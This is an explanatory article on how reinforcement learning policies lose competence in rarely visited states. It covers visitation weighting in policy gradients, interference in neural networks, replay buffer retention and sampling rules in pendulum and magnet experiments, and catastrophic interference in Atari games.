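# How reinforcement learning policies lose competence in rarely visited states

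## Why a policy can get worse where it rarely goes

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent usually produces its own training data as it acts, so the data change as it improves. For example, a robot that has learned to walk without stumbling stops collecting examples of how to recover from a stumble. Further training may then alter the network that once handled stumbles well, even while the robot's average score keeps rising. When someone later pushes the robot, it has to act in a situation that it last practised long ago.

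### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent chooses actions using its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network.

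The return of a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the discounted sum of its rewards. The value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return when it takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is how much better a is than the policy's usual behaviour in s. Many algorithms train an actor network, which is the policy, alongside a critic network, which estimates values.

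The state visitation distribution d(s) is the share of time that a policy spends in each state. Theorists usually discount it too:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in practice, many popular algorithms draw training examples uniformly from recent behaviour, which in effect weights each state by the undiscounted share of time the policy spends in it. A rare state is one that the current policy seldom or never reaches, though a disturbance, an opponent or a user may still bring it about. Some rare states are also danger states, from which a catastrophe can follow within a few steps.

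On-policy learning trains only on data from the current policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy method, runs the policy to collect a batch of data, updates the policy on that batch and then discards the batch. Off-policy learning also uses data from other policies, including earlier versions of the same agent. It commonly stores this data in a replay buffer as transitions (state, action, reward, next state). A retention rule determines which transitions a full buffer keeps, and a sampling rule determines which of those enter a training batch.

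### How visits weight learning

The simplest policy to analyse is a table with a separate parameter θ(s,a) for every state and action. The softmax function turns these parameters into probabilities: π(a|s) is exp θ(s,a) divided by the sum of exp θ(s,b) over all actions b. Policy gradient methods raise the expected return J by moving each parameter along its gradient. For the softmax table, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient as

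∂J/∂θ(s,a) = 1/(1 − γ) × d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s,a)

The advantage determines whether an update makes an action more or less likely, depending on whether the action is better or worse than the policy's average in s. The probability π(a|s) weights each action by how often the policy takes it, so an update barely changes the probability of an excellent action that the policy takes one time in a million. The factor d(s) scales all the updates for s. Suppose a policy spends half its time in one state and one step in 100,000 in another. With equal advantages and action probabilities, the parameters for the common state change 50,000 times as fast as those for the rare one. Agarwal and colleagues describe d(s) as scaling down the learning rate for the parameters of state s.

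The observation is older than deep reinforcement learning. Kakade and Langford (2002) wrote in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that the expected return "is insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", even where the agent needs that improvement to come close to the best possible payoff. Their example has two states, i and j, and a tabular softmax policy. The agent initially spends 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. Learning in i makes the agent more likely to stay there, so it visits j less and learns more slowly in j. The share of time in j falls from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷, and the average reward plateaus for a long time below what the agent could earn, even though the gradient still points toward higher reward.

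They proposed spreading the agent's practice more evenly across states, using a restart distribution μ that lets the trainer choose where runs begin. This is usually possible in a simulator but seldom with a physical robot. But when the class of available policies is limited, the policy that does best from evenly spread starting states may do poorly from the ordinary starting states.

### Comparing two policies

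Kakade and Langford also proved an identity that runs through most later theory, the performance difference lemma. For an old policy π and a new policy π′ with the same starting distribution,

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[Aπ(s,a)], with s drawn from dπ′ and a from π′

The subscripts show which policy each quantity belongs to. To derive the identity, we follow the new policy and, at each step, add the reward to the discounted old value of the next state and subtract the old value of the current state. On average, this difference is the old policy's advantage for the action taken. When we add up the discounted differences, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the start.

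The lemma weights the old policy's advantages by how often the *new* policy visits each state, but the training data come from the old policy's visits. An update can therefore look good on every state in the batch and still lower the return if it sends the agent to states where the advantages are negative or the estimates are wrong.

The distribution mismatch coefficient measures how much two such distributions differ. The form most relevant here is the largest value over all states of d*(s)/μ(s), where d* is the visitation distribution of an optimal policy and μ is the distribution of starting states in training. If the optimal policy spends 1% of its time in a narrow passage and training starts there once in a million runs, the coefficient is at least 10,000. Kakade and Langford bounded the shortfall from optimal return by this coefficient times ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is an upper limit on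 the average advantage still available on the training distribution. The coefficient is finite only if μ gives some probability to every state that the optimal policy visits (Xiao, 2022, *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*). If μ is uniform, the coefficient cannot exceed the number of states.

The coefficient therefore measures coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the states and actions that matter. This measure is limited for safety because it counts only states that the optimal policy reaches by itself. A dangerous state that the agent enters only after an outside disturbance may have d*(s) = 0, in which case it adds nothing to the coefficient. Training can then have near-perfect coverage by this measure but include no practice in recovering from the disturbance.

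### Frozen in a table, eroded in a network

In a tabular policy, a small d(s) slows or stops learning in state s but does not undo it. The parameters for s affect the policy only in s. If the policy never visits s, their gradient is zero and its behaviour there stays the same, right or wrong. Agarwal and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with exact gradients and a small enough step size, no update lowers the value of any state. Sampling noise can break that guarantee, since one unlucky visit may push a parameter the wrong way, but the parameters for s still change only when the policy visits s.

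In a softmax table, the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update using statistics of the policy itself, cancels the weighting by d(s). Agarwal and colleagues show that the number of updates it needs does not depend on the number of states. Their result assumes exact advantages, but an agent has no fresh data for estimating the advantages in a state it does not visit.

A neural network uses the same weights to produce its output in every state. This is why it can handle states it has never met, but also why training on some states changes its output for others, an effect called interference. When interference destroys a large part of an earlier competence, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. A policy erodes in a rare state only when that state provides little corrective signal and training on common states interferes through the shared weights. A table with a separate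 entry for each state has no interference, and training soon corrects new mistakes in states the agent visits often.

A calculation for a hypothetical policy with two actions, "go" and "stop", illustrates the mechanism. In common state A, "go" is right, and its logit (the number that the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts into a probability) is w. In rare state B, "stop" is right, and the logit for "go" is 0.5w + v. The term 0.5w represents features that A and B share, such as an open road ahead, and v represents what the network has learned about B alone. Let v = −3, and let training on A raise w.

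| w | Chance of "go" in A (right) | Chance of "go" in B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.88 |

The policy chooses the right action in B 92% of the time at the start and only 12% of the time by the end, although no update has used any data from B. If "go" had been the right action in B, the same sharing would have improved the policy there, also without data from B. Interference does harm when the network represents two states similarly but they require different actions. The policy also loses competence in B early in training. Under plain gradient ascent, the rise from 6 to 10 takes about fifty times as many updates as the rise from 1 to 6, because the gradient in A shrinks as "go" becomes nearly certain.

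Now let the agent visit B occasionally. Write p(A) and p(B) for the chance of "go" in each state, G for the amount by which "go" beats "stop" in A, and C for the amount by which it falls short in B. With one learning rate for both parameters, the logit for "go" in B changes in proportion to

0.5 × d(A) × p(A)(1 − p(A)) × G − 1.25 × d(B) × p(B)(1 − p(B)) × C

The first term is interference from A. The second is the correction from B, which acts through v and, more weakly, through w. Suppose B is 100,000 times rarer than A and v is still at −3. At w = 1, the correction outweighs the interference only if C is more than about 112,000 times G. The required ratio of C to G falls to about 395 at w = 6 and about 17 at w = 10. A severe penalty can therefore offset rarity in expectation, but a moderately severe one does so only after the wrong action has become fairly likely.

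An expectation is an average over many runs, and a single run may go a long time without visiting B. If B comes up once in 100,000 steps and each update uses 2,000 steps, about 98% of updates contain no example of B. In those updates the correction is zero, whatever the size of the penalty, and w keeps rising. The probability of going 300,000 steps without a visit is about 5%. By the time a visit comes, the policy may already prefer "go", so the correction comes only after a catastrophe. PPO also limits the correction, because it restricts how far one batch can move the policy.

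Better optimisation does not necessarily cure this. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) describes a task in which the network fits the policy's own data as well as possible and the policy still settles on the worse option. The agent chooses between two branches, S and E, and must then reproduce the values of two features out of three. Its internal code has only two dimensions, so some features have to overlap. Branch S never presents features 1 and 2 together, so the best code for an agent that always picks S gives them the same direction and loses no reward. Branch E does present them together. Its base reward is 0.5 higher, but the errors caused by this code subtract 1.0, so E yields −0.5 against 0 for S and the agent keeps choosing S. An agent that chose E and refitted its code would earn 0.5, still using only two dimensions.

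Errors in E count towards the fit only in proportion to how often the agent goes there. In this task, the best code still incurs the full penalty on E until the agent picks E about 38% of the time, so occasional visits do not help. Shi and colleagues then derive a condition under which replay does help. If a fraction α of the training data comes from a replay store in which a share ν belongs to the neglected branch, that branch keeps a training weight of at least αν even when the policy has stopped choosing it. With α = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, the minimum weight is 2%. Whether that is enough depends on how much a single code must compromise between the branches. The trap in this model also requires more features than dimensions.

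A related conflict can arise in actor-critic systems when the actor and critic networks share their first layers to save computation. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the critic dominates training, the shared layers may become good for predicting values but poor for choosing actions.

### When the value estimates are wrong

The advantage in the gradient formula is an estimate, and it too can be inaccurate where data are scarce. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, add this error to the performance difference lemma. An update improves the return by at least 1/(1 − γ) times the average estimated advantage minus the average value error, where both averages are over the states and actions that the *next* policy will visit. An update can therefore make the policy worse even if the critic is perfectly accurate on the states the current policy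 visits, because the next policy may visit different ones.

The effect can be traced in Four Rooms, a small grid world where the agent moves noisily from the top left to a goal at the bottom right. The optimal policy usually takes the upper route, but continues along the lower one if noise has carried the agent there. Around iteration 50 of training with PPO, the critic overestimated the values along the left wall. By iteration 60 the policy had learned to avoid the bottom-left room. Between iterations 80 and 90 the return collapsed, and the policy's true value in that room fell steeply. The return then recovered because the agent learned to keep away from the room. After 195 iterations the policy was still weak there, and an agent that noise had pushed towards the room would turn back to the upper route instead of continuing along the lower one.

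Average return therefore recovered without the policy regaining the lost skill. The demonstration uses a single toy environment, and Sandhu and Parr inferred the cause from snapshots of the network's predictions, without a separate experiment to isolate interference. Their method holds the target policy fixed while a second policy gathers data, and updates the target only when the value estimates have settled. In Four Rooms, this produced the optimal policy, including in the lower room, with 40 target updates in the 195 rounds. Across sixteen Atari games, the method scored significantly higher than PPO on six and significantly lower on none. On simulated robots, its median score was about equal to PPO's. These scores are average returns, so they do not measure competence in rarely visited states.

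### Why average return hides the loss

In the two-state illustration, suppose B comes up once in 100,000 episodes and choosing "go" there lowers that episode's return by 100 times the ordinary return. Always choosing "go" in B, rather than never, would lower the mean return by 100/100,000, or 0.1%. As the chance of "go" in B rises from 0.08 to 0.88, the mean therefore falls by about 0.08%. Over the same period, the chance of the right action in A rises from 0.73 to almost 1, so the learning curve goes up.

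The measured loss is usually zero, because an evaluation of 1,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of including B. An evaluator needs about 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing B at least once. A larger penalty changes the true mean but doesn't make B more likely to appear in the evaluation.

The performance difference lemma shows that a policy's expected return does not depend on how it acts in states it never reaches. We can compare any policy with a second one that chooses actions at random in those states and is identical everywhere else. The average advantage of one over the other is zero in the states the first policy visits, because the two act identically there, and the visitation is zero in the remaining states. Every term in the lemma is therefore zero, so the two policies have the same expected return.

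Mazoure, Doan and colleagues (2020) use this to compress policies in *Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. They observed that most policies cover only a small part of the state space. Their pruned policy copies the original's action frequencies in the states that appeared in N recorded runs and acts at random in all others. By a theorem they take from earlier work, pruning changes the return, with high probability, by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N. The bound is loose, since with 100 states and four actions, a million runs only limit the change to about 5% of the largest possible return. But it holds regardless of how good the original policy was in the states where the pruned one acts at random. This is convenient for compression, but for safety it means that a policy with a sound emergency response can have practically the same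 score as a policy with none.

### Four conditions that look alike

A policy that fails in a rare state, or that nobody has observed there, may be in one of four conditions. These conditions call for different remedies, but ordinary performance figures do not distinguish them.

The policy may *never have learned* the right behaviour. Kakade and Langford give the example of a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead backwards, so an agent acting at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until it does, it has nothing to learn from. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a similar chain in which even the exact gradient shrinks exponentially with the chain's length, although the policy is far from optimal. A tiny gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it does not visit the states where it could improve. In that case, preventing forgetting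 does not help, and the agent needs new experience through exploration, demonstrations or restarts.

The policy may have *learned the behaviour and lost it*, as in state B of the illustration. In that case, an earlier version of the network has the missing skill, and replay or another knowledge retention method (one that maintains a network's earlier behaviour while it learns something new) could have preserved it.

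In a rarely visited state, the critic's *value estimates may be outdated*. They may describe an older policy or be extrapolated from other states. The policy may still act correctly there, but the next updates will rely on the wrong estimates and can make it worse, as happened in Four Rooms. The remedy is to collect new data from the state before the policy changes.

Finally, the policy may be *correct but untested*. It may have generalised the right response from common states or retained it from earlier training, but there is no evidence to confirm that the response is right.

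To tell the conditions apart, an evaluator has to place the agent in the rare state, run both the current policy and saved earlier versions from there, and compare the critic's estimate with the agent's actual return.

| Condition | Earlier versions, placed in the state | Current policy, placed in the state | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Fail | Fails | May be right or wrong |
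| Learned and lost | At least one succeeds | Fails | May be right or wrong |
| Outdated value estimates | May succeed or fail | May still succeed | Differs from the measured return |
| Correct but untested | May succeed or fail | Succeeds | Close to the measured return |

The conditions can overlap, because a wrong value estimate often comes just before a loss. The test also works only if the evaluator knows which state to try and has kept the earlier versions. Without saved versions, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent lost a skill or never had it.

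## Pendulum swing-up: a replay buffer that loses one direction

A replay buffer can reduce this kind of loss by letting an agent keep training on states that its current policy no longer visits, but only while it holds data from those states. Its capacity is fixed, and the usual retention rule, first-in-first-out, deletes the oldest transitions to make room for new ones. Once the policy has settled into a routine, transitions from that routine gradually replace the varied data from early training. De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, studied this effect in a simulated pendulum. Its state has only two dimensions, so they could plot the whole policy as a surface and see what happened to it in states the agent had stopped visiting.

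### The task and the learner

The pendulum starts at rest, hanging down from a motor. The agent must swing it up and balance it upright. Because the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum in one movement, the agent has to swing it to one side first and then use the momentum to carry it up on the other. The state consists of the angle and the angular velocity, and the action is a voltage between −3 and 3 volts. At each step the agent receives a penalty that grows with the pendulum's distance from the upright resting position and with the voltage. Clockwise and anticlockwise swings earn the same return.

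Each episode lasts 200 steps (four seconds at 50 actions per second), so a buffer of 10,000 transitions holds the latest 50 episodes. The agent explores by adding random noise to its actions. Since strong exploration can damage a physical robot, de Bruin and colleagues reduced the noise to 10% of its initial strength over the first 500 episodes.

The learning algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy actor-critic method for continuous actions. The actor outputs one action π(s) for each state. For each transition in a training batch, the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error:

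δ = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s,a)

This compares the critic's estimate for (s,a) with a target that combines the reward the agent actually received and the estimated value of the next state. The algorithm adjusts the critic to reduce δ², and adjusts each actor weight θ in proportion to

∂Q(s,a)/∂a × ∂π(s)/∂θ, with a = π(s)

The first factor is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action. The update raises the voltage that the actor chooses in s if this slope is positive and lowers it if the slope is negative.

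### One run at episodes 100, 390 and 507

By episode 100, strong exploration noise had filled the buffer with transitions from much of the state space. The actor could swing the pendulum up and balance it in both directions, though it favoured one of them.

The favoured direction stayed the same for the next 300 episodes, while the noise shrank. By episode 390 the buffer held only data from about episode 340 onward, clustered around a single path. Updates that refined the swing along this path had also changed the actor's output elsewhere, and the policy had lost its earlier ability to swing the pendulum up the other way. Ordinary episodes did not require that ability, because the pendulum always started from the same position and the favoured swing still worked.

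Then the favoured direction changed. Since both directions earn the same return, training can switch the policy from one to the other. After several rapid changes, the policy at episode 507 could no longer balance the pendulum at all. De Bruin and colleagues give two reasons. Each change of direction quickly altered the mix of data in the small buffer, which can destabilise training by itself. The agent also returned to states on which the critic had not trained for a long time, so the actor's updates there relied on the critic's outdated slopes.

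An outdated slope can train the actor in the wrong direction even when the critic's value estimate is only slightly off. In a hypothetical example, the voltage a runs from −1 to 1, and the true value in some neglected state is 0.2a plus a constant, so a positive voltage is better. Training on other states shifts the critic's estimate to −0.05a plus the same constant. The estimate is now wrong by at most 0.25, but its slope has changed sign, so every actor update in that state lowers the voltage. The algorithm makes no actor updates there while the buffer contains no transitions from the state. When the policy changes direction and these states return to the training batches, the actor starts training on the wrong slope and continues until new data corrects the critic.

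The three snapshots come from a single run that de Bruin and colleagues chose as an illustration, but average performance over 50 runs with this buffer also fell as exploration decreased.

### Restoring the missing variety

A buffer large enough to keep all 400,000 transitions of a run largely prevented the collapse and very reliably led to a near-optimal policy. However, the two buffers also differed in how they supplied training batches. The small buffer sampled at random, while the large one used prioritized replay, which favours transitions with a large temporal-difference error. Further runs separated the effects of storage and sampling. A buffer of 10,000 transitions sampled from the entire run did as well as storing everything, and prioritized replay mainly made learning faster, so most of the protection came from which transitions the buffer kept.

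A more direct test varied the data at a fixed buffer size. Before storing a transition, de Bruin and colleagues sometimes replaced its state or action with a random one and used the simulator to calculate the correct next state and reward. They did this to 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the transitions, and repeated this with buffers of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They measured stability by the average score over the last 100 episodes, on a scale where a random controller scores 0 and a near-optimal one scores 1. On the pendulum, replacing some of the transitions made learning far more stable, whether they randomised the state or the action. The effect was strongest in small buffers.

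The result supports an earlier finding by de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2015), in *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning*, that DDPG can fail when its data cover too little of the state-action space. They stressed the importance of negative experiences far from optimal behaviour, which an agent rarely produces once it is good at its task.

The need for variety also depends on the algorithm. The 2018 experiments included a deep Q-network (DQN), which has no actor and picks whichever of 15 fixed voltages it estimates to have the highest value. Having more random transitions seemed to make it perform worse. A DQN works as long as the best action has the highest estimate, even if the other estimates are inaccurate. DDPG needs the critic's slope with respect to the action to be right, which requires data on the results of different actions.

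### A steel ball for which variety was harmful

The second task looks similar but gave the opposite result. An agent controls the currents through four electromagnets to move a steel ball along a short track to a fixed position. The state again has two dimensions, the ball's position and velocity. The small first-in-first-out buffer did best. The full buffer with prioritized replay significantly limited final performance, and adding random states also lowered it.

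De Bruin and colleagues explain the difference by how easily the network can generalise. The pendulum problem is symmetric, so much of what a network learns about one direction also applies to the other. The force of a magnet on the ball, by contrast, changes sharply with the ball's position, and the critic must be very accurate in the states the policy visits. It may not reach that accuracy if it also has to fit everything the agent did in early training. Random actions in the usual states did less harm, and a well-chosen share of them even helped slightly, because the force depends linearly on the squared currents that serve as actions.

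De Bruin and colleagues repeated the test with networks that had more than 40 times as many parameters. The larger network learned more from the full buffer than the small one did, but it still did worse than either network trained on only the latest 10,000 transitions.

An earlier study of the same device suggests that the harm done by varied data depends on how narrow the recent data have become. In *Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention*, De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2016) tested each policy from its usual starting state and from several others. They used three magnets, a buffer of ten episodes and exploration noise that decayed exponentially. With only real transitions in the buffer, performance began to fall at about episode 1,500, even from the usual start. With only random transitions, the policy did somewhat better from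 the other starting states but significantly worse from the usual one. An even mix eventually gave the best results on both tests.

The ten-episode buffer probably explains much of the disagreement with the 2018 result, where the buffer held 50 episodes and the noise never fell below 10%. Another 2018 experiment fits this explanation: when the agent controlled the ball 200 times a second instead of 50, the same 10,000 transitions covered only 12.5 episodes, and first-in-first-out went from the best retention rule to the worst. The shorter time span was only part of the cause, because storing a smaller share of the transitions, so that the buffer reached further back, improved the results but not to the level at 50 actions a second. Each action also has a smaller effect at a higher control rate, which makes good and bad actions harder to tell apart.

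### What each retention rule does to rare transitions

Under first-in-first-out, a buffer with capacity C keeps every transition for exactly C steps, however unusual it is. In the 2018 experiments, the algorithm replayed each transition eight times on average. With a larger buffer and the same rate of training, it would still replay each transition eight times on average, but over a longer period, so fewer updates would pass between the last replay of a rare event and the next time it happens.

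**Reservoir sampling** keeps a random sample of all the transitions so far. Once the buffer of size C is full, the transition at step i enters with probability C/i and replaces a randomly chosen one. Each stored transition then survives the next step with probability i/(i + 1), so the transition from step i is still in the buffer with probability C/i × i/(i + 1) = C/(i + 1). The newest transition enters with the same probability, so at every step all the transitions so far are equally likely to be in the buffer.

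If dangerous events occur at a constant rate, a reservoir holds no more of them on average than a first-in-first-out buffer of the same size. The reservoir helps when such events were more common earlier in training. Suppose an agent falls once in 1,000 steps during its first million steps, and once in 10 million after that. After 10 million steps, a reservoir of one million contains about 100 of the 1,000 early falls, while a first-in-first-out buffer contains 0.1 falls on average. A reservoir that is too small changes so slowly late in training that it may not represent the current policy well enough.

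**Coverage-based retention**, from the 2016 study, deletes transitions where the buffer is most crowded. For each stored transition x, it calculates the density

(1/N) × Σ exp(−Σ (x_d − y_d)²/c_d)

The outer sum runs over all N stored transitions y, and the inner sum over the dimensions d of the state and action. The constants c_d set how close two transitions must be to count as neighbours. The new transition overwrites the one with the highest density. This rule protects isolated transitions because they have few neighbours, even if the agent experienced them only once.

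De Bruin and colleagues combined this buffer with an ordinary first-in-first-out one. Drawing 25% of the training data from the coverage buffer worked better than drawing 50% or 75%. Compared with first-in-first-out alone, it improved performance from both the usual and the unfamiliar starting states. But calculating the density takes a lot of computation, and they later judged it practical only for small problems.

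**Retention by exploration noise** is a substitute that takes less computation. It ranks transitions by how far the exploration noise moved the action away from the policy's choice, and tends to overwrite those with the least noise. An earlier version, in *Off-policy experience retention for deep actor-critic learning* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2016), compared stored actions with the current policy's choices, but measuring the original noise worked better. The rule keeps the strongly exploratory actions of early training. It does not specially protect a dangerous event with an outside cause, such as a push, if the agent was acting with little noise at the time.

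**Retention by temporal-difference error** tends to overwrite the transitions the critic already predicts well. If interference later makes those predictions worse, the buffer no longer has the data to correct them. In the 2016 study, a buffer using this rule had no transitions from much of the state space after 2,000 episodes, and the policy performed worse than with a first-in-first-out buffer. In 2018, the rule did well on six simulated robot tasks with constant exploration and noise-free sensors.

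### How often a dangerous transition reaches a batch

Keeping a rare transition in the buffer has no effect on training unless the sampling rule also draws it. The table assumes a first-in-first-out buffer of one million transitions, random batches of 256, and dangerous transitions that occur independently.

| Share of dangerous transitions | Average number in the buffer | Chance that the buffer holds none | Batches per dangerous transition drawn |
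|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | about 390 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 37% | about 3,900 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 90% | about 39,000 |

The last row averages over periods when the buffer holds a dangerous transition and periods when it holds none. While the buffer holds one, about one batch in 3,900 includes it, so an agent that trains on one batch per step replays it about 256 times in a million steps. The buffer then deletes the transition, and the network trains only on common states until the next dangerous transition arrives, which takes 10 million steps on average.

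Prioritized replay can greatly raise or lower these odds. De Bruin and colleagues used a version that ranks transitions by the size of their temporal-difference error and draws the one at rank k with probability proportional to 1/k^0.7. In a buffer of one million, ten dangerous transitions at the top of the ranking would fill about five places in every batch of 256. At the bottom, one of the ten would appear about once every 1,300 batches, less than a third as often as under uniform sampling.

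Their rank depends on the critic's error, which is a poor measure of danger. If the critic correctly predicts a fall, the transition ranks near the bottom, even if the actor has forgotten how to prevent the fall. The ranking can also be out of date, because the algorithm recalculates an error only when it replays the transition. If interference makes the critic worse in a rare state, a transition from that state keeps its old low rank until it is next replayed. For a single transition at the very bottom, that takes about 13,000 batches on average.

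Noise is another problem because faulty measurements also produce large errors. De Bruin and colleagues compared replay methods with noisy sensors and motors. When they used temporal-difference error for both retention and sampling, the position readings in training batches contained about 17% more noise than when they retained transitions by exploration noise and sampled at random. Under these conditions, prioritized replay consistently did worse than random sampling. Importance weights, which shrink the updates from transitions that the algorithm draws too often, can correct this bias but may also cancel the benefit of varied data.

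### Choosing a rule

No rule was best on every task, so de Bruin and colleagues advise choosing one based on what is known about the problem. They suggest keeping all transitions at first. If the agent reaches 90% of its final performance long before the run ends, the number of steps it took to get there is a reasonable buffer size. On the steel ball task, this gave a buffer of 84,000 transitions, which further testing reduced to 42,000. Keeping only part of the data also gave the best result on all six robot tasks. For a simulated arm that reaches for random targets, keeping less than a tenth worked best.

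First-in-first-out suits tasks that require precision along a narrow path. It is risky when exploration decreases during training, especially if quite different behaviours earn similar returns, as with the two swings of the pendulum. Reservoir sampling or retention by exploration noise is safer in those cases. Temporal-difference error can still determine which transitions to replay, as long as a more stable rule determines which to keep.

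These guidelines base the buffer size on ordinary performance, which hardly depends on rare states. A designer who followed them for the steel ball would shrink the buffer until the score stopped improving, without checking how well the policy still performed from unusual positions. The 2016 test from several starting states is a better guide where disturbances matter.

### Replay methods in 2025 and 2026

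Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) point out in *Endpoint Replay* that widely used implementations of nearly all popular off-policy algorithms still draw at random from a first-in-first-out buffer of one million transitions. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (2026) describes the same weakness seen in the pendulum and proposes sampling unusual transitions more often.

Recent experiments also confirm that a buffer can be too large as well as too small. In *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), small buffers caused severe and unstable forgetting because the training data changed quickly, while very large ones brought back outdated transitions. Intermediate sizes gave the least forgetting and the best performance. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a buffer of the latest 10,000 transitions with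 a reservoir of the same size, in agents that learn a model of their environment. Deleting old data helped most after a permanent change in how the environment responded to actions. A broader history was more useful when earlier conditions could come back, as an occasional hazard does.

Panahi and colleagues identified a problem with saving a few rare transitions on their own. The training target for a transition (s, a, r, s′) includes the critic's estimate for s′. A full buffer usually also contains a transition that starts at s′, and training on it keeps that estimate accurate. If the buffer has kept only the transition into s′, no update corrects the estimate, and training on other states can shift it arbitrarily. Training on the saved transition then pushes the critic toward a wrong value for s.

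To test this, they trained agents to a good level in Pinball, a simulated game in which a ball has to get past obstacles, and then replaced the buffer of 10,000 transitions with one of 1,000. For some agents the smaller buffer held a reservoir sample, and for others it held every tenth transition. In both groups, the errors in the target values kept growing and performance declined. Reservoir sampling had given good results on the pendulum, but there the buffer was larger and the state space was easy to cover.

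The Endpoint Replay method keeps a small buffer of recent transitions and compresses older ones into blocks of ten steps. Each block stores its first state and action, the discounted sum of its rewards, and the state and action at which the next block begins. The algorithm therefore also updates every state-action pair whose estimate it uses in a target. A batch of 32 contains 28 recent transitions and four blocks.

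On twelve Atari games, a buffer with a tenth of the usual storage did better than the full buffer of a million entries in six games, equally well in one and slightly worse in five. With a fiftieth of the storage, it matched or beat the full buffer in five games. Reservoir sampling did poorly in both settings.

Endpoint Replay saves storage but does not extend the agent's memory. With a tenth of the storage, it holds 90,000 blocks of ten steps, which cover about 900,000 steps, roughly as many as the ordinary buffer. With a fiftieth of the storage, it covers only about 110,000 steps, so an event that happens once in 100,000 steps would occur about once in that span. A dangerous step also has only a one in ten chance of falling at the start of a block, where the method stores its state and action. If the step falls anywhere else, the method keeps only its reward, as part of a sum.

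The training rule for the blocks can also underestimate rare losses. Old blocks record the behaviour of weaker policies, so the method gives more weight to returns above the current estimate than to those below it. Suppose the weights are nine to one, and an action leads to a loss of 100 in 1% of cases and no loss otherwise. The average loss is 1, but the estimated loss converges to about 0.11. Panahi and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable for highly random environments. Ordinary updates on the recent transitions counteract this optimism, but only while those transitions include examples of the loss.

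## Atari games: training on one part of a game changes play elsewhere

The pendulum policy lost its second swing after the replay buffer dropped the data for it. A large buffer hides much of the forgetting within a single task, according to earlier work cited in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025). But interference can also keep an agent from improving while the relevant data are still in the buffer. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect within single video games, which researchers had usually treated as one task each. Their agents belong to the DQN family and mostly follow the greedy policy, which takes the joystick action with the highest estimated value.

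### A second network that starts at the plateau

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must navigate a series of rooms full of obstacles. The agent was Rainbow, an extended DQN, with a bonus reward to encourage exploration. It quickly reached 6,600 points and then made no further progress in 200 million frames of training.

Fedus and colleagues then trained a second agent, which they called the Memento agent, that began every episode at the point where the first had stopped. It reliably got past the plateau and scored up to 14,500. It made progress whether its network started as a copy of the first agent's or with random weights. A single agent stayed at 6,600 even when it trained for longer or had a network as large as the two agents' networks combined.

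The paper's explanation is that the first network must still get the agent through the early rooms while it learns about the later ones, and updates for the later rooms make its value estimates for the early ones less accurate. The second network can overwrite its estimates for the early rooms without harm because its agent never plays them. The paper rules out a lack of exploration as the cause because the first agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the plateau.

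To repeat the test on the whole Atari benchmark, the researchers took an episode from the trained agent's buffer and started the new agent from the first state where the episode reached its highest score.

| Change to the Rainbow agent | Median improvement in score |
|---|---|
| Second network, one starting state at the plateau | 25.0% |
| Second network, several such starting states | 11.9% |
| Twice as much training | 3.3% |
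| Twice the network capacity | 7.4% in the main text, none in the appendix |

With one starting state, the second network improved the score in 75% of the games. For a plain DQN the median improvement was 17%.

These controls show that neither longer training nor a larger network explains the gain. But the second agent has its own weights and also collects all its experience beyond the plateau, which the first agent reaches only at the end of a good run. The first agent's buffer may have held too little experience from there to learn from. Fedus and colleagues also did not test whether the second network could still play the early rooms. A cleaner test would train one network from both starting points and check whether it could learn one part of the game without losing the other.

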